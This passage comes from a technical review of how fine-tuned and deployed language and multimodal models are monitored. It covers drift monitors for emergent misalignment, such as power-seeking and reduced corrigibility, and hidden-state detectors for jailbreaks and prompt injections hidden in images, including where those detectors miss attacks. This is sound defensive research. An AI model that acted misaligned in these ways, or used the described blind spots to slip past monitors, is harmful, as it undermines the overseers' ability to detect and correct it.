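| Adapted set | 5% | 20% | 13% |
| Spatial features found | 711 | about 1,400 | about 2,800 |

The last figure is an estimate because Batra and colleagues applied the wording filter to only 400 of InternVL's 28,955 candidates and extrapolated. For PaliGemma 2, they also found 1,061 features linked to unsafe requests and 1,070 linked to text in images.

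Batra and colleagues then checked how much the features depend on the image by keeping the question and replacing the picture with plain grey. Activity fell by 36.8% in the features for reading text, but by only 8.3% in the spatial features. They take these drops as confirmation that the features are grounded in images. The evidence seems weak for the spatial features, which kept more than nine tenths of their activity without the picture. Much of that activity presumably comes from the question.

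### Removing a feature to see whether it matters

A feature can change during fine-tuning without affecting any answer. To find out, Batra and colleagues removed one feature's direction from the hidden states and tested the model again. With v for the direction, scaled to length 1, and y for a hidden state,

y(new) = y − (y · v)v

For the street photograph and the "bus" direction, this leaves the remainder from earlier, (−0.16, 0.12, 7), which has a bus score of zero. Batra and colleagues did this at every layer, to the outputs of the attention step and the small network as well as to the running total, so that later steps couldn't add the direction back. They changed only the text positions, not the image tokens.

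The test was Visual Spatial Reasoning (VSR), a public dataset in which the model judges whether a statement about the position of things in a picture is true. Removing one of the top features lowered accuracy by an average of 10.1 points in LLaVA-MORE, 12.3 in PaliGemma 2 and 14.6 in InternVL3.5. The largest drop, 30.6 points, came from removing a PaliGemma 2 feature for "right side of". Accuracy changed by at most 1.5 points on general questions about images and by at most 2.7 on statements about non-spatial relations, such as "wears" or "holds". Removing randomly chosen features from the same layers of PaliGemma 2 lowered accuracy by 0.5 points on average.

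These results are good evidence that some features matter specifically for spatial questions. They don't show how much a typical feature among the 711 or 1,400 matters, because the averages cover only the eight to ten features per model with the largest reported losses. Batra and colleagues also tested each feature on the examples that activated it most. Some of these sets were small. Naghashyar and colleagues list between 94 and 846 questions per feature for LLaVA-MORE, so the loss of 13.3 points for "across from" amounts to 12 or 13 answers. Removing a feature also affects text positions, so it may damage how the model processes the words "across from" as well as how it uses the picture.

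The filters seem necessary. When Batra and colleagues chose features by contrastive firing alone, removing them lowered scores by 15.1 points on spatial questions and 25.9 points on general ones, so these features supported far more than spatial reasoning. When they also required features to belong to the adapted set, removal no longer hurt general scores, but it barely affected spatial scores until they applied the wording filter as well.

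They also trained an autoencoder on LLaVA-MORE from a random start. Its ten top-ranked spatial features were active for every spatial example, and removing them made no difference. This supports using a warm start, although Ghosh and colleagues' results on text-only models suggest that the training data was small for an autoencoder trained from scratch.

Another experiment comes closest to monitoring because it compares two versions of the same multimodal model. PaliGemma 2 has a pretrained version, which can already process images, and a version trained further on instructions. Batra and colleagues removed the same ten features from both. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, for four of those features.

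| Relation | Pretrained | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| right side of | −2.1 | −30.6 |
| touching | −4.8 | −12.1 |
| ahead of | −10.3 | −10.3 |
| behind | +1.6 | −8.0 |

Over all ten features, the average loss grew from 3.2 to 12.3 points. A developer could use the same test to check whether an update has made the model depend more on a feature, which neither a cosine nor a shift vector can show. However, the comparison favours the later version because Batra and colleagues found the features in that version. A version that already does poorly on spatial questions also has less accuracy to lose.

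### Cost, detail and assumptions

| | Khayatan and colleagues | Batra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models compared | Two versions of a multimodal model | Mainly a text-only model and its multimodal version |
| Main cost | Running both models on the same photographs | Training one autoencoder per layer, on eight A100 graphics processors |
| Detail | Usually 20 concepts for one word at one layer | 16,384 or 32,768 features at every layer |
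| Main assumption | Photographs in a concept move together, in a straight line | A feature keeps its number, and a turned direction means a changed role |
| Likely blind spot | Words nobody chose, and photographs where the word disappears | Features that are rarely active, and image content that never reaches a text position |

For one word in LLaVA, 20 concepts of 4,096 numbers each take up 81,920 numbers, while the autoencoders for LLaVA-MORE have about 8.6 billion weights over 32 layers, slightly more than the language model they describe. The finished autoencoders for LLaVA-MORE and PaliGemma 2 are free to download from the Oxford researchers' page, OX-PIXL's *MMDiff*, but a team would still have to train them further for each new version of its own model. It would also need an existing dictionary to start from, which for now limits MMDiff to models built on a few well-studied language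 models.

Khayatan and colleagues' method suits a team that knows which words it cares about and wants a check after every update. MMDiff is better for a broad search before a major release. Restricting MMDiff to one or two layers would reduce the compute needed, since the autoencoders train separately.

A compromise that takes less work is to leave the dictionary as it is and apply it to the hidden states of both versions of the model. The team can then compare how often each feature is active on the same images, without new training or matching. Because a fixed dictionary can't represent a new direction, the part of each hidden state that it fails to reconstruct is also worth examining.

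Text-only research offers another design, the crosscoder. An article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website for interpretability research, describes it as a single autoencoder trained on the hidden states of both models at once. This gives both models one list of features. The weakness for monitoring is that training tends to favour shared features over those unique to one model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) explains that a shared feature lowers the total error more because it helps rebuild both models' hidden states. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), existing crosscoders are also not sensitive enough to detect the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning causes.

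It is also unclear how much any of these methods adds to a comparison of the models' answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that having a language model describe the differences in behaviour worked about as well as methods based on sparse autoencoders. They used text-only models. A team with a small budget should probably compare answers before training 32 autoencoders.

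### Whether a change is harmful

Fine-tuning is supposed to change a model, and these methods measure wanted and unwanted changes in the same units. In the version of LLaVA trained on places, harmless training almost completely replaced a concept as a side effect, and a harmful change could be much smaller.

The direction of a change doesn't show whether it is harmful. A feature for weapons might become more active after an update because the developer taught the model to recognise and refuse requests for weapons, or because the new training data taught it to help with them. A removal test wouldn't distinguish these cases, since the feature would affect the answers in both. When Batra and colleagues searched for features linked to unsafe requests, they judged what was unsafe using a benchmark that people had already sorted into categories such as self-harm and privacy, not the comparison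 of dictionaries.

Before fine-tuning, a team can write down which concepts it expects to change. If it is training a model to read chest X-rays, changes in concepts for lungs and ribs need little explanation. But a person should review a change of the same size in a concept for faces or knives, along with the photographs where that concept changed most and the original and fine-tuned models' answers to them.

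## Recognising harmful change while a model is being fine-tuned

Comparing dictionaries shows how far each concept has moved, but a person still has to decide whether the change is harmful, and nobody can do that every few minutes during a training run. A team can instead learn from past cases. It fine-tunes a model on several datasets, some harmful and some not, and saves copies, called checkpoints, along the way. It then records each checkpoint's internal changes and behaviour, fits a formula that predicts the behaviour from the internal changes, and applies that formula to checkpoints from later runs.

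Most of this research concerns emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, in models fine-tuned to write insecure code. Gulati and Raval's Gemma model is a multimodal case, but researchers have tested the monitors described here only with text.

### Seven directions and 115 prompts

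The most thoroughly tested of these monitors comes from Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that tell the model to show it and five that tell it to do the opposite. They combined every system prompt with the same 30 questions, such as "Is it ever okay to lie?", which gave 150 hidden states with the trait and 150 without it. They read these at the last input token, just before the answer begins, at one middle layer. The trait direction is

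d = (average with the trait − average without it) / (length of that difference)

The "bus" direction was built this way earlier. To choose the layer, the researchers added the directions to the hidden states and looked for a layer where this strongly changed the answers without making them incoherent. The directions come from the model before fine-tuning and stay fixed afterwards.

At every checkpoint, the monitor runs 115 neutral prompts through the model. There are 25 each on technical, ethical, emotional and casual subjects, and 15 that put the model under pressure, for instance to agree with the user. None of them mentions the traits, and the model doesn't have to write any answers. The monitor averages the hidden states at the last input token and computes, for each trait,

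drift = (h̄ₖ − h̄₀) · d / ‖h̄₀‖

where h̄₀ is the average before fine-tuning and h̄ₖ the average at checkpoint k. Dividing by the length of h̄₀ puts different models on one scale, because these lengths differ by a factor of about 80.

Suppose the average hidden state is (6, 2, 3) before fine-tuning and (5, 2.4, 3.5) at a checkpoint. The change is (−1, 0.4, 0.5), and the original state has a length of 7. If the harmlessness direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), the drift is (−0.6 + 0.32)/7, or −0.04. If the power-seeking direction is (0, 0.6, 0.8), the drift is (0.24 + 0.4)/7, or +0.09. By this measure, the model has become slightly less harmless and more power-seeking. The full monitor produces seven such numbers per checkpoint.

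### From drift to an alarm

To interpret these numbers, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned four text-only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2). They used rank-16 LoRA and four calibration datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, a mostly harmless mixture with some harmful requests that the assistant obeys, and mathematics problems as a harmless control. Three runs per dataset, with 13 checkpoints each, gave 156 checkpoints per model.

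Each checkpoint also answered 72 open-ended questions, and GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment. The misalignment rate was the share of answers that scored below 30, after excluding refusals, code and incoherent text. The researchers then fitted a random forest for each model to predict this rate from the seven drift values. A random forest is a set of decision trees that sort checkpoints into groups, for example by whether harmlessness fell by more than a certain amount. For each checkpoint, it predicts the average misalignment rate of the calibration checkpoints in the same groups.

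A checkpoint counts as dangerous if its measured misalignment rate is above 6%, and the monitor raises an alarm if the predicted rate is above 6%. The researchers chose this threshold using only the calibration data. With 72 usable answers, four misaligned ones give a rate of 5.6% and five give 6.9%, so a single answer can change the label. The standard error at a true rate of 6% is about 2.8 points, so some of the monitor's apparent errors near the threshold could be errors in the labels.

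The test used three datasets that had played no part in calibration: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with sinister associations. Of the 468 checkpoints, 217 were dangerous. The monitor missed four of these (a false-negative rate of 1.8%) and raised five false alarms on the 251 safe ones (2.0%), with an AUROC of 0.989. Nghiem and colleagues gave several other readings the same calibration and test:

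| Reading | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Main drift axis only | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| Length of the whole shift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| "Evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The autoencoder had only 256 features, so its poor result is weak evidence about the much larger dictionaries described earlier. The choice of traits matters, because seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%.

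These error rates probably make the monitor look better than it is. Training on the number sequences never made any model dangerous, so all 217 dangerous checkpoints came from the two sets of bad advice. The calibration data already included bad medical advice. In another test, the researchers removed all advice from the calibration data and added a dataset that encourages reckless behaviour in extreme sports. The monitor then missed 7.6% of the dangerous checkpoints from training on bad advice, compared with 68% without the sports data.

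This happens because a random forest averages rates from its calibration data, so it can't predict a rate above the highest in that data. Without the advice and sports data, Qwen and Gemma had no calibration checkpoints above 6%, so no drift, however large, could have set off the alarm. Mistral had 65 such checkpoints from other kinds of data, and its monitor missed only 1.9%. A team therefore has to make its own model misbehave during calibration, though not necessarily in the way it wants to detect.

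### Why the size of the drift is not enough

Models can drift equally far during fine-tuning and still differ widely in misalignment, so a simpler monitor that raised the alarm whenever a model had moved far enough could mislead. A single axis accounts for 78.6% of the variation in the seven drift values across the 48 calibration runs, and movement along it mostly means less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. Two Llama runs had both moved 0.49 along this axis, but the one trained on insecure code had a misalignment rate of 4.0%, while the one trained on subtle misinformation had a rate of 29.2%.

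Combining the traits into one number hides which trait changed. The axis gives harmlessness a weight of about 0.6 and helpfulness about 0.5, so a fall of 0.5 in harmlessness alone and a fall of 0.6 in helpfulness alone would both count as about 0.3. Yet a model that has only become less helpful may not be dangerous.

Nghiem and colleagues tested this with the sports data. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 prompts with reckless answers, and separately on the same prompts with safety-conscious answers. The reckless answers produced misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, compared with at most 0.5% for the safe ones. Yet the safe answers caused 72% as much drift as the reckless ones in Llama, and 65% as much in Qwen. The seven-trait monitor still separated the two conditions fairly well, with a miss rate of 6.2% and a false alarm rate of 0.9%, although it missed four of Qwen's eight dangerous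 checkpoints. Every checkpoint it missed had a measured misalignment rate between 6% and 8.4%.

Drift also builds up with time. In longer runs on harmless instructions, an alarm based only on the main axis would have flagged about 69% of checkpoints. Accounting for the number of training steps removed nearly all of these false alarms.

A monitor may not need all seven traits. Tracking only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility led to the same decisions as tracking all seven, and tracking honesty alone missed only 2.8% of dangerous checkpoints. So a well-chosen direction can do far better than the axis along which models drift most. However, the most useful traits differed between models, and a team wouldn't know in advance which one to keep.

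### Persona vectors and CANARY

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, and used them to monitor, predict and reduce changes in a model's character during fine-tuning. A persona vector is also a difference between two averages, but it comes from the model's answers, not from the last token before them. In the version that *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) uses, the formula is

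v = average of h(x) over answers with the trait − average of h(x) over answers without it

where h(x) is the average hidden state over all the tokens of answer x. These directions seem to be stable features of a model. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, found that they formed within the first 0.22% of the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, a text-only model, and could still steer the finished version. That is some reassurance for anyone who wants to use a fixed direction as a ruler, though the directions kept changing somewhat throughout pretraining.

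Nghiem and colleagues rebuilt the persona vector for "evil" from 1,000 pairs of evil and helpful answers. As the table shows, it missed few dangerous checkpoints but flagged a quarter of the safe ones. Other ways of fitting the formula cut false alarms to 8.4% but raised misses to about 15%. The comparison isn't quite even, since it sets one persona, measured with only 20 prompts, against seven traits. Using several persona vectors together might work better.

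Both approaches need examples of the trait and a set of labelled training runs. Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, proposes a detector that needs no labelled examples of harm. (This is a different Parekh from the one who led the work on CoX-LMM.) The detector runs 10 to 30 ordinary prompts through the original and fine-tuned models and takes the difference Δh between their hidden states at the last token. It passes Δh through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model, sets the features associated with style and formatting to zero, and rebuilds the rest:

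score = ‖rebuilt Δh without the style features‖²

If the rebuilt difference is (0.3, 0.4, 2) and the 2 comes entirely from a punctuation feature, removing that feature lowers the score from 4.25 to 0.25. The alarm goes off when the average score is more than two standard deviations above the average for harmless fine-tuning, so a team still needs some harmless runs for reference.

Parekh fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on medical advice with between 1% and 20% harmful examples. CANARY's AUROC was 1.000 at every level. It was about 0.5, which is chance, when the added data was random text or a harmless legal persona. On SmolLM2-1.7B, the AUROC was lower, at about 0.82, because scores for harmless runs varied much more. The AUROC on the Qwen model fell to between 0.82 and 0.86 with rank-4 LoRA instead of standard fine-tuning, because such a small add-on shifts the hidden states less.

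Parekh argues that an attacker gains little from rank-4 LoRA because it also limits how much harm the training can do. Nghiem and colleagues' results only partly support this. Averaged over their models, rank 4 produced much less misalignment than rank 16 (7% against 23%), but Mistral still reached 18% at rank 4. LoRA is so widely used that this weakness would matter even if no attacker exploited it.

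The gap between clean and contaminated models was 3.28 standard deviations with 1% harmful data and 3.67 with 20%, with no steady rise in between. This is harder to explain, because twenty times as much harmful data should presumably have widened the gap more than this. The perfect scores warrant some caution until someone repeats the experiment on models with more than 2 billion parameters, the largest size tested here.

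### Measuring drift from answers alone

A customer of a closed model can't use any of these methods. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, October 2026) describes an alternative that requires only the ability to ask the model questions. One set of 30 questions tests whether the model turns down resources or influence that its task doesn't need, and another 30 test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question comes in six wordings. The instrument also includes 35 plainly harmful requests. Another language model sorts the answers into categories, such as seeking extra access, declining it or hedging. Drift is the change in the percentage of aligned answers.

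Kaplan's main contribution is to measure the instrument's own error. Every version of a model answers everything twice, and since nothing has changed between the two rounds, the true difference is zero. On self-interest, the measured difference was typically about 3 percentage points, and it was statistically significant for 2 of 40 versions, which is what chance would produce. The smallest drift that the instrument would detect 80% of the time is

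minimum detectable drift = 2.8 × standard error

With 30 questions, the noise came to about 3 points for a model that nearly always gave the aligned answer, and 6.5 to 11 points for models whose answers varied more. Halving the noise takes four times as many questions. A better judge would barely reduce it, because most of it comes from the models' own randomness.

Kaplan then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers with a controlled share of harmful ones. The developers of Qwen3.5 present it as a step towards "native multimodal agents", but Kaplan used it only in text chat. It can reason in writing before it answers, and Kaplan tested it with this setting on and off. He also took internal readings with Nghiem and colleagues' published code. The table shows results for Qwen, all relative to a version trained only on correct advice:

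| Harmful share of training data | Internal power-seeking reading, % of full shift | Self-interest, reasoning off (points) | Self-interest, reasoning on (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | −4.7 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 49% | −15.0 | −0.9 |
| 75% | 71% | −30.4 | −1.2 |
| 90% | 94% | −36.1 | −8.7 |
| 100% | 100% | −42.9 | −12.1 |

Internal readings depend heavily on the choice of baseline. For Qwen's power-seeking trait, training on correct advice caused a shift roughly double the extra shift caused by the harmful answers, yet correct advice didn't make the model less aligned on self-interest. If correct advice moves a reading by 2 units and harmful advice moves it by 3, only 1 of those 3 units is related to harm. A team that compared its fine-tuned model with the original would therefore see a large change whether or not its data was harmful.

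A single overall score would have been misleading here too. In a preliminary run with seven kinds of question, the fully harmful training lowered the overall score by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise, while the score for self-interest alone fell by about 18 points.

### Do internal changes come first?

An internal alarm would be most useful if it went off before the model began to misbehave, whether that means at an earlier training step or with a smaller share of harmful data.

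There is only weak evidence that the alarm comes before the change. Of Nghiem and colleagues' 36 test runs, 24 became dangerous. In four of these, the alarm came before the measured rate crossed 6%, in 16 it came at the same checkpoint, and in four it came afterwards. The average lead was only 0.4 steps, with checkpoints 10 steps apart, though it was 10 steps for Llama on risky financial advice. All five false alarms occurred in runs that later became dangerous, so they could count as early warnings.

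This timing is unsurprising, because the researchers fitted the formula to the misalignment rate at the same checkpoint. A team that wants advance notice could instead fit a formula that uses the seven drift values to predict the rate two or three checkpoints ahead, though this would need testing. For now, the monitor's advantage is that it takes less work to run. It needs one pass over 115 prompts, while the behavioural test needs 72 written answers and two judgements of each. A team could run the monitor at every checkpoint and the behavioural test only after an alarm.

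Another proposed warning sign is a sudden turn in the direction in which LoRA weights are changing. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. A turn appeared around step 200 of the first phase, but none appeared in the later phases. Once the safe and risky answers were matched in length, the third phase made the model misaligned again, so a monitor relying on a turn would have missed the change. The test covered only one model and looked at weights rather than hidden states.

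Frequent behavioural tests may give enough warning on their own. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested checkpoints every five steps while models from four families learned to write insecure code. In the runs that became misaligned, an average of 93% of the task learning happened before any misalignment appeared. A developer could have stopped training at that point and kept most of the task learning. Stopping early would be less useful if the harmful examples were a small part of a long and otherwise valuable training run.

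Results conflict for smaller shares of harmful data. CANARY flagged models with 1% harmful data, while a method that exaggerates the differences between the two models' outputs found nothing below 7.5%. But that method was tested on only 30 prompts. By the rule of three, finding no harmful answers in 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to 10%, so a larger test might have found the problem at a smaller share. CANARY also raised an alarm at the first checkpoint of a run with 5% harmful data, which shows that it can react quickly but not that harmful answers would have followed.

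In Kaplan's experiment, most of the trait readings had barely moved at 7.5% harmful data. At 25%, the power-seeking reading had completed 20% of its full shift, while self-interest in Qwen's answers with reasoning off had completed 11%. This small lead may be noise, because the power-seeking reading can differ by 16% of its full shift between two training runs on identical data. The internal readings had a large lead only over the answers Qwen gave after reasoning.

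In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) predicted alignment scores after fine-tuning from hidden states recorded before it. This is the earliest signal, but those hidden states are the same whatever data the developer then uses, so they can't show whether a dataset is harmful. They could help a team choose which questions to test.

### What a multimodal version would need

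The monitors above depend on harmful fine-tuning moving models in a few consistent directions, and there is good evidence that it does so in text-only models. Nghiem and colleagues found that five directions accounted for at least 96.9% of the variation in each model's drift, far more than random drift would produce. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that three of the five most important attention heads (parts of the attention step) were the same in every misaligned version it examined.

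One similar-looking result for multimodal models comes from Gulati and Raval, who report that 10 components hold 60–70% of the variance in their misaligned Gemma3-4B. However, they analysed the fine-tuned model's hidden states, not the change from the original model. They don't give the same figure for the original, whose hidden states might be just as concentrated. Their formula also doesn't subtract the average hidden state, which can dominate the result. For example, if two hidden states were (10, 1) and (10, −1), the first direction would hold 99% of the "variance" even though the states differ only in the second number.

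Their steering experiment is more encouraging. They calculated the average difference between the fine-tuned and original models' hidden states, which is the quantity a drift monitor projects onto traits. Subtracting 1.7 times this difference at layer 20 lowered the average misalignment score from 71 to 50, and adding half the difference raised it to 79. So the average shift accounts for part of the harmful behaviour in at least one multimodal model.

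A team building a multimodal monitor would first have to check whether trait directions derived from text also work for questions about images. *Personality Vector* (2025) gives some reason to think they will. It took weight changes that gave text models a personality, added them to a multimodal model, and found that the model's responses to images changed to match. But weight changes aren't directions in hidden states, so the team should also derive directions from prompts with images and compare them with the text-derived ones.

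The 115 neutral prompts would need counterparts with photographs, documents and screenshots, and the monitor should keep the image and text readings separate. An average over both could hide a problem like the one in Gulati and Raval's rank-8 model, which behaved normally on text but not on images. The monitor can still reasonably take its readings at the last input token.

Calibration would take the most resources. Nghiem and colleagues' design requires 12 training runs and about 11,000 graded answers per model, and asking every question with and without an image would double the grading. The runs should include harmful and harmless answers to the same questions about the same images. Gulati and Raval's face data would be a starting point because it pairs each question with a safe and a harmful answer. The judge would have to score misdescribed pictures separately from harmful intent, or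 the monitor would learn to predict a mixture of the two. The team would also have to recalibrate for a new model or training method.

Gulati and Raval suggest monitoring the directions of misalignment as a model continues to learn, but they didn't build a monitor to do this. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a checkpoint monitor on a large multimodal model with image inputs. Their rank-8 model would make a good first test, because a monitor that works only on text prompts might never raise an alarm on it.

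## Reading hidden states during live use to catch unsafe requests and failures

After release, a model's weights may stay the same for weeks while its inputs change with every request. A live monitor therefore has to assess each case individually, checking whether a request is unsafe or whether the model is failing at its current task. The model computes its hidden states anyway, so a detector that reads them can often produce a result before the model generates any output. Researchers have tested several of these detectors with images.

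Two kinds of attack come up repeatedly. A jailbreak is an input designed to get a model past its safety training. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model processes, such as a web page, and meant to override the application developer's instructions. With a multimodal model, an attacker can put either one inside an image.

### Scoring refusal words layer by layer

A model may partly recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it. *HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao et al., 2025) looks for this recognition in the hidden states of the last input token. The method requires no training and has five steps.

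1. Collect refusal words. The researchers gave the model harmful requests with images and noted common words in its refusals, such as "sorry". They then used the logit lens at every layer, looked at the five highest-scoring words and added any that related to refusal. The final list has 20 tokens, including "illegal", "dangerous" and "unfortunately".
2. Turn the list into a refusal vector r, with one entry for each token in the vocabulary. The entry is 1 for tokens on the list and 0 for all others.
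3. Score each layer. With h(ℓ) for the hidden state at layer ℓ and W for the unembedding matrix, the score is F(ℓ) = cos(h(ℓ)W, r).
4. Choose the layers. The researchers averaged the scores over six unsafe examples and six safe ones and took the difference at each layer. They kept the range from the first to the last layer where this difference was larger than at the final layer. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, that meant layers 16 to 29.
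5. Sum the scores over those layers, as the area under their curve, and raise an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the vocabulary has only four words, "bus", "red", "sorry" and "illegal", so r is (0, 0, 1, 1). A harmful request that projects to (1, 1, 3, 5) scores 8/(6 × √2), or 0.94. A question about a bus that projects to (5, 3, 1, 1) scores 0.24. If three neighbouring layers score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, the area is (0.2 + 0.4)/2 + (0.4 + 0.3)/2 = 0.65. Real scores are much smaller, because r has 20 non-zero entries among tens of thousands.

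Jiang and colleagues report these AUROCs on three multimodal models:

| Test set | Harmful inputs | LLaVA | CogVLM | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | Text | 0.868 | 0.834 | 0.762 |
| FigTxt | Text | 0.976 | 0.962 | 0.866 |
| MM-SafetyBench | Mostly images with text | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.910 |
| FigImg | Images of typed text | 0.846 | 0.823 | 0.764 |
| Average | | 0.922 | 0.903 | 0.826 |

The best competing method in their main comparison, GradSafe, averaged 0.798, 0.776 and 0.721 on the same models. The choice of layers made a large difference. In a separate test on FigImg, the AUROC was 0.830 with the chosen layers, 0.640 with all layers, and 0.502 (about chance) with all layers except the chosen ones.

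The highest scores probably overstate how well the method works. The safe examples with images came from MM-Vet, a test of ordinary abilities such as recognising objects, and look quite different from the attacks. Some of the unsafe examples used to choose the layers also appear to have the same format as the test attacks. XSTest is harder because it includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, and the AUROC there was lower for every model.

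### Later refusal signals with images

Jiang and colleagues also tracked how the refusal score changed from layer to layer. For harmful requests in plain words, the score was high at all layers. For disguised requests, it was lower and peaked later, and adding a generated image delayed the peak further. Attacks succeeded more often when the peak came late. The researchers suggest that the model has to combine the image with the text before it can recognise the request, which leaves fewer layers to form a refusal.

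This is a correlation, and a late peak may result from a successful disguise rather than explain why it works. There is some evidence that the chosen layers do affect refusals. When the researchers multiplied the weights of layers 16 to 29 in LLaVA by 1.2, the model refused 49 harmless but suspicious-sounding requests, up from 33. If a monitoring team chooses layers using text prompts, those layers may be too early for images.

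### One detector for text and images

A refusal score is less suited to detecting prompt injections, because an attacker may ask for something a model wouldn't normally refuse, such as a good review of a hotel. Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) use labelled examples instead in *SALLIE*. They ran about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious text and image inputs through a model and stored the last token's hidden state at each layer. The malicious inputs included both jailbreaks and injections under a single label.

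For a new input, SALLIE finds the k stored examples with the most similar hidden states at each layer. The layer's score is the share of these examples that are malicious, and the final score is the average over a range of layers. If k is 5 and three layers have 4, 5 and 3 malicious examples, the scores are 0.8, 1.0 and 0.6, which average 0.8. The text detector for Phi-3.5, a small open model from Microsoft, has a threshold of 0.65, so it would flag this input. SALLIE uses the same stored examples for text and images, but has separate settings for k, the layers and the threshold.

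Azov and colleagues chose thresholds that gave at most 0.1% false alarms on a validation set, then tested SALLIE on 1,559 attacks and 1,060 harmless inputs from other collections. They also ran HiddenDetect, JailGuard (which alters each input eight times and compares the model's answers) and two commercial models that they asked whether the input was an attack. The last four rows combine published rates for jailbreaks and injections, so they are approximate.

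| Detector | Text attacks missed | Text false alarms | Image attacks missed | Image false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALLIE on Phi-3.5 | 34% | 0.5% | 0% | 11% |
| SALLIE on Gemma 3 | 23% | 6% | 29% | 0% |
| SALLIE on SmolVLM2 | 60% | 0.2% | 72% | 0% |
| HiddenDetect | 52% | 2% | 94% | 0% |
| JailGuard | 57% | 8% | 49% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 7% | 0% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 3% | 0% | 26% | 0.2% |

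The commercial models were far better on text, but SALLIE on Phi-3.5 caught all 646 attacks with images. However, its false-alarm rate on images was about 100 times the limit set in validation. The image threshold was only 0.06 with k = 11, so an average of less than one malicious neighbour per layer was enough to raise an alarm. A simpler calibration, which kept settings chosen across two models and adjusted only the threshold, missed 2.5% of the image attacks but raised no false alarms. The first calibration had looked better on the validation set used for both, but it did worse on harmless images in the test.

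Averages also hide complete failures. On Gemma 3, SALLIE missed all 140 injections from one collection, which the researchers rendered as images of text, but only about 1% of the 306 from another. A team should therefore check each source of attacks separately. SALLIE transferred fairly well to Gemma 4, which the researchers hadn't used to choose the shared settings. After they stored the examples again for that model and set new thresholds, it missed 3.6% of image attacks and 33% of text attacks.

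HiddenDetect missed all 200 image jailbreaks from FigStep, although Jiang and colleagues, who developed it, report an AUROC of 0.846 for the same version of LLaVA on FigImg, a test based on FigStep. Both results can be right because AUROC does not depend on a particular threshold. Even if attacks usually score higher than harmless inputs, they can all fall below a strict threshold set on other data.

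SALLIE took 0.2 to 0.7 seconds for a text of 1,000 tokens, depending on the model, and 0.5 to 2 seconds for images, not counting the image encoder. Searching the stored examples took most of the time for images. Compressing Gemma 3's hidden states to 64 numbers cut the search from about 1 second to under 0.05 seconds with nearly the same accuracy. HiddenDetect took about 0.08 seconds for text and 0.42 seconds for images, while JailGuard typically took 12.9 seconds because the model had to write eight answers.

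### Probes in a commercial product

A public service handles far more traffic and much longer inputs than these experiments did. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes Google runs in public versions of Gemini. The study covers what users send but not the model's answers, and its test data was all text, although Gemini also accepts images.

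One constraint was cost, because having a second model of similar ability check every request could double the cost of running the service. A linear probe on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers needs 4,096 multiplications per token, whereas a model with 8 billion weights needs about two million times as many. The study's probes are more elaborate, but the researchers still estimate that they need less than a ten-thousandth of the computation a language model does.

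False alarms were another concern, because almost all requests are harmless and many involve computer code or legitimate security work. When the researchers set thresholds, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

The third constraint was input length. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, and training a probe on long inputs cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The researchers therefore wanted a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

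The simplest design averages the scores of all tokens, which can hide a short harmful passage in a long prompt or a small bus in a photograph. Suppose the probe flags any prompt with an average above zero, and 10 harmful tokens score 5 each while all other tokens score −0.1. In a prompt of 100 tokens the average is 0.41, so the probe catches the attack. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens the average is about −0.1, so the probe misses it. Using the highest single score avoids this problem, but longer prompts have more tokens that could score high through noise. One probe that used the highest score flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

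The design that the researchers selected is a compromise. It averages over a sliding window of ten tokens and takes the highest average:

score = max over t of (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ), summing over the ten tokens that end at position t

Here vⱼ is the score of token j, and αⱼ is a weight that the probe computes from the token's hidden state so that informative tokens count for more. The full probe has ten sets of these weights. The researchers also tried about 2,500 designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions. The best design performed about as well as the sliding window. It improved performance over 13 times as much as picking the best of 100 random training starts typically did.

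The table compares two probes with two Gemini models that received a written instruction to classify each prompt.

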